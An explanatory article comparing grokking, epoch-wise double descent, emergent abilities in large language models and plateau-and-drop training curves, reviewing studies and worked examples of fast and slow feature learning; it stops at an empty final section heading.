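# Grokking, Epoch-Wise Double Descent and Emergent Abilities: One Phenomenon or Several?

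## The four learning curves being compared

Grokking, epoch-wise double descent, emergent abilities, and plateau and drop are four ways in which a neural network's performance can improve late or abruptly. In all four, performance stays flat for a long stretch, or gets worse, before it improves. Each learning curve plots performance against either the training time of one network or the size of a series of networks. The first three names were coined between 2019 and 2022 in studies of toy arithmetic, mislabeled photographs and very large language models, respectively. Researchers still dispute whether the curves look alike because of a common cause.

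### Basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. To train one, researchers feed it examples with known answers (labels), measure how wrong its outputs are, and change every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. This procedure is called gradient descent, and SGD and Adam are two common variants. Each update of the weights is a step, and one pass through all the examples is an epoch.

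Researchers also keep some examples, the test data, out of training. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (Lafon and Thomas, 2024) defines the empirical risk as the network's average error over its n training examples, and the true risk as the probability that it errs on a new example from the same source. Researchers can't compute the true risk directly, so they estimate it from the error on the test data. A network has generalized if it does well on both kinds of data, and has memorized the training data, or overfitted, if it does well only on those.

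The two common scores are accuracy and loss. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and error is the share that are wrong. Loss, in the cross-entropy form that most of these experiments use, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer, averaged over the examples. If the right answer gets a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 97 possible answers has a loss of ln 97, about 4.57. A network that gives the right answer a probability of one in ten thousand, because it is confident in a wrong one, has a loss of about 9.2. These last two networks both have accuracy close to zero, but the confidently wrong one has about twice the loss.

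As training goes on, or as the network gets bigger, training error usually falls until it is almost zero, first reaching that level at the interpolation threshold. The term comes from curve fitting, where a curve interpolates a set of points if it passes through all of them. Beyond the threshold, many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, but they can behave very differently on test data. Lafon and Thomas call whatever leads training to one of these solutions rather than another an inductive bias. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, is a deliberate bias of this sort because it favors solutions with small weights.

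Several of the experiments use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer passes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) through a stack of layers containing attention heads. For each position in the sequence, an attention head computes how much weight to give the other positions and combines information from them using those weights.

### Grokking

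Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in arithmetic tables. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, in which a/b is the number c such that b × c leaves remainder a when divided by 97. So 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. The network trained on a random half of them and was tested on the rest. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4, or that the symbols stood for numbers. The network had two layers, four attention heads and about 400,000 parameters.

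Training accuracy came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and came close to 100% only near 1,000,000. For roughly 99,000 steps, then, the network appeared to have memorized some 4,700 equations and learned nothing about division. This is grokking, in which test performance stays near chance long after the network has fitted its training data, and then rises.

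The delay depends heavily on how much data the network gets. Power and colleagues measured this on a second task, composing rearrangements of five objects. When the training set held 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. Compounded, a cut from 30% to 25% makes that time about five to eight times longer. With plenty of data, the training and test curves rose more or less together, so there was no grokking. On some operations the network never generalized. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorized the training examples, even with 95% of the table. Grokking therefore occurs when the training set is close to the smallest from which the network can generalize in the time allowed.

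Weight decay helped more than any other change Power and colleagues tried, and more than halved the data needed compared with most of them. They left it out of the division run and extended training to a million steps to show how late generalization can start. An explanation of grokking based on weight decay also has to account for that run.

In the same run, test loss rises from about step 100 until about step 100,000, then falls. Test accuracy meanwhile stays near 1%, the rate expected from guessing among 97 answers. Loss can rise while accuracy stays flat because a network that becomes more confident in its wrong answers has a much higher loss but the same accuracy.

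Later work found grokking outside this narrow setting. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and also removed it from arithmetic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that involves no neural network, so the general cause of grokking cannot be specific to transformers.

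### Epoch-wise double descent

In the textbook picture, test error follows a U shape as model size grows, because models that are too small underfit and models that are too large overfit. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) defines double descent as test error that decreases, then increases, then decreases again as the number of parameters grows, and notes that it also appears in random forests, which average many decision trees. Belkin and colleagues named this model-wise version in 2018. The Windows on Theory blog post *Deep Double Descent* (2019) illustrates it with curve fitting. A polynomial of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent, passes through every training point and still tracks the true curve closely, while a polynomial with barely enough parameters to pass through every point fits the true curve poorly.

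Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same shape when they kept the network fixed and varied only the training time. In their standard demonstration, they trained ResNet18, an image classifier, for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They replaced 20% of the training labels with randomly chosen wrong ones, which stayed the same throughout training, and measured test error against correct labels.

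The result depended on the network's size. In small networks, which never came close to fitting the training data, test error fell throughout. Medium-sized networks could just about fit the data by the end of training, and their test error followed a U-shaped curve, so stopping early gave the best result. In large networks, test error fell, rose as the network approached the interpolation threshold, and then fell again as further training undid the overfitting. In some runs, including ones with 10% wrong labels, the final test error was lower than the first minimum.

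To cover model size and training time with one rule, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure T. "Training procedure" here means the whole recipe, with architecture, optimizer and number of epochs included. For a data source D and a small tolerance ε,

EMC(T) = max { n : the average training error of T on n samples from D is at most ε }.

The effective model complexity (EMC) of a training recipe is the size of the largest dataset that the recipe can fit almost perfectly. Suppose, for illustration, that a network can fit at most 10,000 photographs in 20 epochs and at most 200,000 in 1,000 epochs. If the training set has 50,000 photographs, the EMC starts below the size of the dataset and passes it somewhere between epochs 20 and 1,000. Widening the network would also raise the EMC, and in this account it is equivalent to training for longer.

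Under their generalized double descent hypothesis, any change that raises EMC lowers test error when EMC is sufficiently smaller or sufficiently larger than n. When the two are about equal, raising EMC may lower or raise test error. The hypothesis also explains why a transformer did worse when trained on 4.5 times as much translation data. More data moves the threshold, and with it the peak in test error, toward larger models.

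The hypothesis is loose, as its proposers acknowledge. They chose ε = 0.1 by rule of thumb, do not formally define "sufficiently", and do not fully understand what determines the width of the critical zone. The hypothesis can therefore be fitted to many curves after the fact. The definition specifies where the peak should lie but not what causes it. Most proposed mechanisms involve features that the network learns at different speeds.

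Wrong labels matter more to the epoch-wise curve than the hypothesis implies. Nakkiran and colleagues think label noise is only a proxy for a mismatch between the network and the data, so any sufficiently hard problem would produce the same effect. Model-wise double descent did appear with clean labels, for example on CIFAR-100 (a hundred categories) and in translation. But their summary table reports epoch-wise double descent with 10% and 20% wrong labels, across several networks and datasets, and in none of the clean-label runs for which it gives an epoch-wise result.

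*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (Gamba, Englesson and colleagues, 2022) found that large networks fitted the wrong labels too, and predicted them confidently over wide regions around each mislabeled image. The second descent therefore does not happen because large networks learn to disregard bad labels. The finding also conflicts with the polynomial picture of narrow spikes at the bad points. Gamba and colleagues note in passing that training loss does not follow double descent. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a plain-language summary of the 2019 work, describes training error as falling, rising and falling along with test error, but this report does not use that description.

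Double descent is also easy to prevent, since it often vanishes when researchers stop training at the best moment. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), such safeguards may be why it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

### Emergent abilities

The next curve comes from those studies of size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that, as a result, nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

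The main evidence in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" comes from eight few-shot tasks, where the prompt contains a few worked examples and the model gets no further training. The paper plots each model's score against its training compute, measured in FLOPs (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute. Their scores then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, which corresponds to a model with 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters.

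Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, illustrates this unpredictability. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when given one example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, which kept the same general design, later scored well above chance at 540 billion parameters.

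Unlike the previous two curves, a curve of this kind plots a separate, finished model at each point, so it does not show how any single network changed during training. The models also differ in more than size. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion did not, and they mention better training data and architectural differences as possible reasons. The scale at which performance jumps is therefore not a fixed property of the ability.

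*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the definition almost unchanged, alongside the objection of Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) that the choice of metric produces the jump.

### Plateau and drop

In the remaining curve, the training loss stays flat, sometimes for most of the run, and then falls suddenly. During the plateau, the network fails even on its training examples, so the distinction between memorizing and generalizing does not yet apply. On the division task, a network on such a plateau would have a training loss near 4.57, the loss from giving every answer equal probability, whereas a grokking network would have reduced its training loss almost to zero within the first thousand steps.

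Power and colleagues make this distinction. They cite a 2015 experiment by Neelakantan and colleagues that produced a "grok-like" curve on an algorithmic task, but they attribute that curve to difficulty in optimization, whereas their own phenomenon "is specifically about generalization". Test accuracy is flat and then rises in both cases, so telling them apart requires the training curve. In language models, the best-known drop in training loss accompanies the formation of induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

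### The curves side by side

| | Grokking | Epoch-wise double descent | Emergent abilities | Plateau and drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | Training steps | Training epochs | Model scale (training compute or parameters); each point is a different model | Training steps |
| Vertical axis | Test accuracy | Test error | Score on a task, such as accuracy or exact match | Training loss |
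| Training performance when test performance changes | Near perfect, and has been for a long time | Just reaching near-zero error as test error peaks | Loss on text improves smoothly with scale | Changes at the same moment |
| Noisy labels? | No in the original run | Yes in the standard demonstrations | Not part of the set-up | Not required |
| Does test performance get worse first? | In loss, clearly; in accuracy, barely | Yes | No, it stays near chance | Usually not; it stays flat |

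Comparing these curves raises the questions of whether they share a cause and how much of their shape comes from how researchers plot them.

Power and colleagues were the first to argue for separating grokking from double descent, though they wrote only that their phenomenon "might be distinct". Their first reason was that the second fall in test loss came far past the interpolation threshold, by tens of thousands of epochs in some runs, whereas the peak in Nakkiran's experiments sits at the threshold. Their second was that they saw no drop in test accuracy before it improved. In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) report them as claiming outright that the two are distinct, and argue instead that both curves arise when a network learns a poorly generalizing solution quickly and a better one slowly.

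The argument from timing has some force against the effective-complexity account. In the division run, the network had fitted its whole training set by step 1,000, so its EMC was already at least about as large as the dataset, but test loss kept rising for another 99,000 steps. A defender can reply that EMC was not yet "sufficiently" larger than n. Because the hypothesis doesn't define "sufficiently", the run neither confirms nor refutes it. The argument is weaker against an account based on learning speeds, because a long delay may only mean that the better solution forms very slowly.

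The argument from accuracy depends partly on the scale of the plot. Davies and colleagues repeated the division run and plotted test accuracy on a logarithmic axis, which showed a small rise and fall early in training. They traced the rise to an easy rule, that zero divided by anything is zero. Those equations make up about 1% of the table, so a network that gets them all right and guesses the rest scores about 2%, compared with 1% for pure guessing. That difference would be too small to see on an axis from 0 to 100%. After the rise, accuracy on the other equations fell below chance.

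The question about plotting matters even more for emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had already computed the loss for six of their tasks, and it improved steadily among small models whose accuracy or exact-match score stayed at the floor. They did not think this settled the question, because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tasks, where there is no partial credit to leave out. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer metric shows continuous improvement.

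The horizontal axis can also be misleading, at least for model-wise double descent. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) replaces the parameter count with an estimate of how complex a network's predictions on test data are. It finds that bigger networks are not necessarily more complex by that measure, which removes the apparent conflict with the textbook U-shaped curve. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) finds that in a well-known example on handwritten digits, the second descent begins exactly where the experimenters changed how they initialized the networks, so it may be an artifact of that change. On CIFAR photographs, however, double descent in the number of hidden units persisted when every network was initialized the same way.

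## How fast and slow features produce epoch-wise double descent

Linear regression trained by gradient descent can produce epoch-wise double descent, even though it has no hidden layers. Gradient descent learns some directions in the data much faster than others. If the fast directions carry label noise and the slow ones carry clean signal, test error falls, rises and falls again.

### Why gradient descent learns high-variance directions first

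A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. For a model with a single feature, let x be the average of that feature's squared values over the training examples (its variance, if the feature averages zero), and let w* be the weight that fits the training examples best. Half the mean squared error on the training data is ½x(w − w*)² plus a constant, and its slope with respect to w is x(w − w*). Each step of gradient descent with learning rate γ subtracts γx(w − w*) from w, which multiplies the remaining distance to w* by 1 − γx. After t steps, a fraction (1 − γx)^t of the original distance remains.

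A feature's variance therefore determines how fast its weight is learned. With γ = 0.1, a weight on a feature with variance 1 covers half the distance in about 7 steps, while one on a feature with variance 0.01 needs about 690. A feature that barely varies has little influence on the predictions, so changing its weight hardly reduces the loss and the gradient on that weight is small.

With many correlated features, changing one weight changes the best values for the others. Rotating the axes to the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix (its principal components) removes this interference, so each direction follows the formula above independently, with its own eigenvalue as x.

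### One error curve per direction

Label noise pulls w* away from the true weight. The pull is stronger in low-variance directions, because a weight on a feature that hardly varies has to change a lot to fit an error in the labels. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, work out the consequences for a model whose weights start at zero, whose true weights have an average square of 1, and whose test inputs vary equally in every direction. If σ is the variance of the noise in a direction, their solution gives an average test error in that direction of

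error(t) = (1 − γx)^(2t) + (σ/x)(1 − (1 − γx)^t)²

The first term, the bias, is the signal the model has yet to learn, and it falls from 1 to 0. The second, the variance of the model's predictions (not of a feature), is the noise the model has absorbed, and it rises from 0 to σ/x. The sum of the two terms is U-shaped if there is noise and otherwise only falls. The total test error adds up these sums over all directions.

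In an example with two directions and a learning rate of 0.1, the fast direction has x = 1 and σ = 0.8, and the slow one has x = 0.01 and no noise.

| Step | Fast direction | Slow direction | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 8 | 0.445 | 0.984 | 1.429 |
| 45 | 0.786 | 0.914 | 1.700 |
| 300 | 0.800 | 0.549 | 1.349 |
| 2,000 | 0.800 | 0.018 | 0.818 |

By step 8, the model has fitted 57% of both the signal and the noise in the fast direction. The missing signal adds 0.19 to the error, down from 1, and the noise adds 0.26. By step 45, the model has fitted nearly all the noise in the fast direction and has barely started on the slow one. After that, the fast direction's share of the error stays nearly constant, and learning the slow direction lowers the total. Test error doesn't fall below its first minimum again until about step 230, so a rule that halts training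 after 100 steps without improvement would end with a best test error of 1.43. The second descent doesn't remove the noise that the model fitted in the first 45 steps, which accounts for 0.80 of the final error of 0.82.

The shape of the test error curve depends on σ in the fast direction. Below about 0.21, the gain in the slow direction always outweighs the damage in the fast one, and test error falls throughout training. Between about 0.21 and 1.6, test error shows a double descent and is lowest at the end of training. Above 1.6, the double descent remains, but test error is lower at the first minimum than at the end. At σ = 2, for example, it is about 1.66 at the first minimum and 2.0 at the end.

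The second descent depends as much on which directions are noisy as on how noisy they are. If the slow direction also had σ = 0.8, its error would fall to a minimum of 0.99 around step 12 and then rise toward σ/x = 80, with no second descent.

### Removing the effect by aligning the curves

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, proved that when a linear model has many more training examples than features, its test error stays close to a sum of U-shaped curves of this kind. They assume that noise affects all features equally, which seems to contradict the calculation above. The results differ because, in their model, a feature that varies little in training also varies little in the test data, so a large error in its weight adds little to the test error.

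Their two-feature example has true weights of 1.5 and 10 on features with standard deviations of 1 and 0.15. Each feature contributes 2.25 to the initial error, but the model learns the second about 44 times more slowly. The sum of the two features' error curves has the double-descent shape.

Their remedy is to give each feature its own step size, chosen so that all the curves reach their minima at the same step. In the example above, a step size 100 times larger for the slow direction would make both directions learn at the same rate. Test error would fall to 0.57 at step 12, compared with 0.82 after 2,000 steps at the single rate, and then rise without a second descent. Training would therefore have to stop at the minimum to get the lower error.

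Heckel and Yilmaz argue that layers in a neural network play the part that features play in a linear model. They trained a two-layer network on data from a linear rule with no label noise, using the same step size for both layers, and saw double descent. Cutting the second layer's step size from 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ removed the double descent and lowered the error. To explain this, they examined the network's Jacobian, the matrix of how much each prediction responds to each weight. Its largest singular values, which correspond to the directions the network learns fastest, came mostly from the second layer.

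They then trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. In a five-layer convolutional network, a smaller step size for the final layer eliminated the double descent and improved the best early-stopped error. In ResNet-18, smaller step sizes for the later half of the layers also eliminated the double descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* counts such layer-wise learning rates among the useful by-products of double-descent research.

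The theory for neural networks is much weaker than the theory for linear regression. For two-layer networks, Heckel and Yilmaz prove only an upper bound on the error, and the proof requires a width that grows with the tenth power of the number of examples, which no real network has (they think the exponent can be reduced). They have no theorem for the image classifiers. The step-size experiments are still good evidence, since changing the step sizes based on the theory had the predicted effect.

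### Weight decay and the slow features

Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, added weight decay to the picture. Their model has a teacher, which is a fixed linear rule that generates the labels, and a student, which is a linear model that learns from them. The student sees the teacher's inputs through a matrix that scales some directions by a large factor and the rest by a small one. The ratio of the two factors is the condition number κ. Test error then depends on only two quantities:

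test error = ½(1 + Q − 2R)

R measures how well the student's weights align with the teacher's, and Q measures the squared size of the student's weights, both after the scaling. Fitting signal raises both, whereas fitting noise raises only Q. Suppose the student has learned the fast half of the signal and no noise. Then R = Q = 0.5, and the error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. If it next fits noise until Q = 0.9, the error rises to 0.45. Learning the slow half afterwards adds 0.5 to both R and Q, and the error drops to 0.2.

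Stopping gradient descent after t steps is roughly equivalent to training to convergence with a penalty of strength 1/(γt) on large weights. Weight decay with coefficient λ adds to this penalty, so the total is λ + 1/(γt), which never drops below λ however long training lasts. A feature that would need many more than 1/(γλ) steps to learn therefore stays unlearned.

Pezeshki and colleagues compared this model, with κ = 100, to ResNet-18 networks trained for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 15% wrong labels, averaging over 50 random seeds. The model and the networks behaved in the same way as weight decay varied. With strong weight decay, they neither learned the slow features nor overfitted the fast ones. With intermediate weight decay, they overfitted the fast features but still did not learn the slow ones, so test error followed a single U. They learned both sets of features only with weak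 weight decay, and test error then showed a double descent.

The match is qualitative, because one plot shows misclassified images and the other shows squared error. Pezeshki and colleagues also did not identify the slow features inside the ResNet. They describe κ = 100 as making some features 100 times faster to learn, but in their equations learning speed grows with the square of the scaling factor, so the ratio is 10,000. When they raised κ to 100,000, the slow features took so long to learn that the model simply overfitted. They suggest in passing that grokking may be a related case in which the slower features are learned very late.

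### How much label noise it takes

Stephenson and Lee asked when epoch-wise double descent occurs. In their model, every feature has a true variance of 1, and directions differ in speed only because a finite training sample varies more along some than others. The eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix measure this variation, and their spread depends on the ratio of features to examples. At a ratio of 0.1, the eigenvalues lie between about 0.47 and 1.73, so no direction is much slower than the rest. At a ratio of 1, they range from 0 to 4, which includes some very slow directions. At a ratio of 4, the nonzero eigenvalues lie between 1 and 9.

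Stephenson and Lee put noise only in directions with an eigenvalue of at least 1. Clean, slow directions are therefore plentiful only near a ratio of 1. The paper's phase diagram, which maps behavior against this ratio and the amount of noise, shows double descent only there. Near that ratio, test error falls throughout training when there is little noise. Above a noise threshold, double descent appears and the model is best at the end of training. Above a higher threshold, the model at the first minimum of test error is better. Farther from a ratio of 1, noisy data leads to ordinary overfitting, where test error rises and stays high.

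They also found that the early-stopped model gets abruptly worse as the noise crosses the lower threshold. The same happens in the two-direction example. At σ = 0.2, test error never rises, so training continues to a final error of 0.2. At σ = 0.25, a rule that stops at the first minimum ends training at step 18 with an error of 1.17, though further training would have reduced it to 0.25.

The weakest part of the model is where it places the noise. Stephenson and Lee found no epoch-wise double descent anywhere on the map when the noise was equal in every direction. They defend their choice informally, by showing that randomly shuffled labels do not affect all directions equally, and leave open which noise model best fits real networks.

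They tested the predictions on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, at four widths and with 0 to 10% wrong labels, averaging over 10 random seeds. They left out CIFAR-100 because its original labels are too ambiguous for a study of small amounts of noise. With clean labels, test error fell steadily at every width. The two narrower networks showed little or no double descent at any noise level. The standard network and a wider one showed a small bump at 2.5% wrong labels, about as large as the random jitter in the curve, and a clear double descent above that. At the standard width, the end of training gave the lowest error with 2.5 to 5% wrong labels, and at the larger width with 2.5 to 7.5%. With 10%, the first minimum was lower than the final error. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) likewise reports that with about 5% wrong labels the second peak in test accuracy can be higher than the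 first, so a stopping rule needs a long patience setting.

Stephenson and Lee did not confirm one prediction of the linear model, that double descent should disappear again in very large networks. They suggest their networks may have been too small.

The 2.5% figure comes from one architecture and one dataset. It agrees with the clean-label runs of Nakkiran and colleagues, which showed no epoch-wise double descent, and with *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), where removing the label noise removed the effect. But epoch-wise double descent may not require noisy labels, since Heckel and Yilmaz's two-layer network showed it without them. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) found it in the test loss of classifiers that sort particle collisions into four types, when the types occurred in their natural, unequal proportions but not when they were balanced. The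 paper suggests this is because imbalance changes how fast the network learns individual features, though the unbalanced dataset was also almost nine times larger. For increasing model size rather than training time, *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob, 2026) derives extra error peaks from differences in variance between data sources alone, with noiseless labels.

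### Two ways to remove it, and the strain on effective complexity

Stephenson and Lee removed double descent from ResNet-18 in two ways. One was to keep only the largest principal components of the training images, which had noisy labels. Double descent vanished when they kept 100 components, which hold 90% of the variance. The network could still fit the training data, but it generalized worse, as expected if the discarded components were informative and slow to learn.

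In the other experiment, they trained the network as usual, then replaced its final layer at each point in training with the weights that layer would reach if it trained forever on the current features, which they computed with a formula. The double descent disappeared at every level of label noise up to 40%, and whenever labels were noisy the test error was lower than with standard training.

This seems to conflict with Heckel and Yilmaz, who eliminated double descent by slowing the final layer's learning. Stephenson and Lee in effect trained that layer to completion at once. Both changes disrupt the usual order in which the parts of the network learn, so they support the view that timing matters, but they don't settle which part is slow. The formula also relies on an approximation that amounts to heavy label smoothing, which may account for some of the improvement.

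Stephenson and Lee argue that their results count against the effective-complexity hypothesis. Their modified procedure eventually fits more samples than the training set contains without a peak in test error, which they call, strictly speaking, a counterexample. The hypothesis also has no term for noise, so it doesn't explain a threshold at 2.5%.

These results aren't a counterexample, because the hypothesis allows test error to go either way when effective complexity is about equal to the size of the dataset, and a curve without a peak is consistent with that. They do show that the hypothesis doesn't predict which networks will have a peak. Heckel and Yilmaz's linear result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. A model with far fewer features than examples can't fit its noisy training set however long it trains, so its effective complexity stays well below the size of the dataset.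 Under the hypothesis, its test error should only fall, yet it can show double descent. A defender can answer that Nakkiran and colleagues framed the hypothesis for neural networks on natural data. That saves the hypothesis but gives up the claim that crossing the interpolation threshold causes the epoch-wise curve.

### Two layers, and what the linear account leaves out

In a network with one layer of weights, the speed at which each input direction is learned depends only on its variance. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2024) analyzes two layers with no nonlinearity between them, starting from weights arranged so that each direction evolves independently. Test error is still a sum of curves, one per direction, and none has a double descent by itself. But with two layers, the speed also depends on how strongly a direction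 correlates with the correct output, and if the layers start out balanced in size, it depends mainly on this correlation. A feature that varies a lot can therefore still be learned slowly if it is only weakly correlated with the correct output.

Olmin and Lindsten also showed that double descent in their model requires one direction's error curve to have an inflection point, where its bend reverses, between the times when the fastest and slowest directions reach their minimum error. With one layer and two directions, overfitting in the fast direction must already be leveling off while the slow direction is still improving. In their simplest one-layer case, if noise makes up half of the fast direction's final weight and 80% of the slow one's, the fast direction must have at least 6.2 times the variance of the slow one for double descent to occur.

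With two layers, a direction's error can also stay on an initial plateau and start falling quickly only after the fast direction has begun to overfit. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for double descent. In the two-direction example above, it holds at any noise level because the slow direction has no noise, yet there is no double descent below σ = 0.21.

Borkar (2025), in *A Dynamic View of the Double Descent*, reaches a similar conclusion using the mathematics of systems with a fast and a slow time scale. He presents it as a plausible explanation, but he describes the curve as training error, while in the experiments the test error falls, rises and falls again.

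Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*. They trained fully connected networks with three, five and seven layers on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels, and tracked the loss on correctly and incorrectly labeled images separately. The seven-layer network fitted only the correct labels for the first 100 epochs. From then until about epoch 7,000, it fitted the wrong ones and its test loss rose. Its test loss then fell again. The smaller networks trained for ten times as long and eventually fitted both kinds of label about as well, but had no second descent. Kubo and colleagues conclude that differences in learning speed can't explain why a network generalizes well after fitting wrong labels almost perfectly.

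The researchers compared the networks' average activations for correctly and incorrectly labeled images of the same category. These averages drifted apart in the later layers as training went on, and the activations for correctly classified test images resembled those for the correctly labeled group. The researchers propose that this separation lets the network overfit only the mislabeled images. Separation can't be the whole cause of the second descent, because the five-layer network separated the two groups about as well but showed no second descent.

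Under their proposal, the damage from noise could shrink if a network can confine the wrong labels to a few inputs. In the linear theory the damage is permanent, and test error improves only because the model learns something else. Heckel and Yilmaz found that the variance part of the error in their convolutional network kept increasing throughout training, which favors the linear theory, at least for that network.

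## One model for both curves: patterns learned at different speeds

The linear theory shows how a model can get worse and then better, but not how a network can stay near chance for 99,000 steps and then get nearly everything right. Davies and colleagues used the same idea of components learned at different speeds in a more abstract model, which they meant to cover grokking as well.

"Unifying Grokking and Double Descent" claims that both grokking and epoch-wise double descent occur when a network first learns fast patterns that generalize poorly, and training ultimately favors slower patterns that generalize well. It also claims that patterns develop with model size much as they do with training time. If so, grokking should also appear across a series of networks of increasing size.

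### From patterns to accuracy

A pattern is one way of getting inputs right, such as a rule of thumb, a stock of memorized answers or a correct method. At time t, pattern i classifies a given training example correctly with probability

p_i(t) = γ_i / (1 + exp(−α_i(t − b_i)))

This is an S-shaped curve. Its ceiling γ_i is the pattern's reach, the share of training examples it eventually handles. The pattern is halfway to that ceiling at time b_i, and α_i sets how steeply it climbs. If α_i = 0.001 and b_i = 50,000, the pattern is below 1% of its ceiling at step 45,000 and later climbs from 10% to 90% of it in about 4,400 steps.

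The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does. The model treats the patterns as independent, so

training accuracy = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

Test accuracy needs one more number per pattern. This is g_i, the quality of its generalization, which runs from 0 to 1. Let P_A be the probability that exactly the patterns in the set A succeed on an example, and let G(A) be the average of their g values. Then

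test accuracy = Σ_A P_A · G(A)

The averaging works as if the network assigned each test input at random to one of the patterns that can handle it. Davies and colleagues then allow one pattern k to be "preferred", so that whenever A contains k, G(A) equals g_k, whatever other patterns A contains. This preference represents the inductive bias of training.

### Three patterns, two curves

Davies and colleagues use three patterns. The heuristic develops early and generalizes well, the overfitting pattern develops a little later and generalizes badly, and the slow pattern develops last, generalizes well and is the preferred one. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the heuristic and the slow pattern generalize fully (g = 1) and the overfitting pattern not at all (g = 0). Write h, o and s for the current probabilities of the heuristic, overfitting and slow patterns. The sum over sets then reduces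 to

test accuracy = s + (1 − s) · h · (1 − o/2)

The overfitting pattern has a reach of 1 in both examples below. Only the reaches of the other two patterns differ.

| Patterns fully developed | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy without the preference rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heuristic reach 0.7, slow reach 0.8** | | | |
| Heuristic | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Heuristic and overfitting | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
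| All three | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| **Heuristic reach 0.02, slow reach 1** | | | |
| Heuristic | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Heuristic and overfitting | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With the larger heuristic, test accuracy goes from 0.70 to 0.35 to 0.87, which is double descent. With the tiny heuristic, it goes from 0.02 to 0.01 to 1.0, which is grokking. The drop is always half the initial test accuracy, so it is barely visible in grokking.

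Davies and colleagues point out that changing these two reaches is enough to move from one curve to the other. So although the model is built around learning speeds, what separates double descent from grokking in it is how much of the task an easy rule can solve. This is a plausible account of the two standard experiments, since a classifier can get many photographs right from crude cues, while almost no division problems modulo 97 have a shortcut.

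### How much the assumptions supply

The last column of the table shows how much the model depends on the preference rule. Suppose there is no heuristic, the network has memorized everything, and the slow pattern has fully developed. Each test input can then be classified by the slow pattern, which is always right, or by memorization, which is always wrong. Without a preference between them, test accuracy levels off at 0.5. In the double-descent example it stops at 0.56, below the first peak of 0.70. Real networks reach nearly 100% on the division task, so the model needs the preference. But it assumes the preference without explaining why training favors the slow pattern, which is a large part of what needs explaining about grokking.

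The dip in the middle also comes from the assumption that the patterns are independent. Because of it, the overfitting pattern fits examples that the heuristic already handles, and the averaging rule then gets half of them wrong at test time. If the overfitting pattern covered only the 30% of examples that the heuristic missed, test accuracy would stay at 0.70.

The long wait before grokking also depends on the S-shaped curve. In the linear theory, a slow direction improves fastest at the first step. An S-shaped pattern can have no effect for tens of thousands of steps because b is a free parameter, separate from the steepness α. "Slow" in this model can therefore mean late, gradual or both. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that, oddly, whether their model gets an input right depends on whether that input was in the training set. A real network's output depends only on the input and the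 weights. They keep the simplification to represent networks that do better on examples they have seen.

The model shows that the same ingredients can produce both curves. The earlier linear theories derive the learning speeds from the variance of the features but have no separate number for how well each feature generalizes. Davies and colleagues include that number but do not derive the speeds.

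### The division experiments

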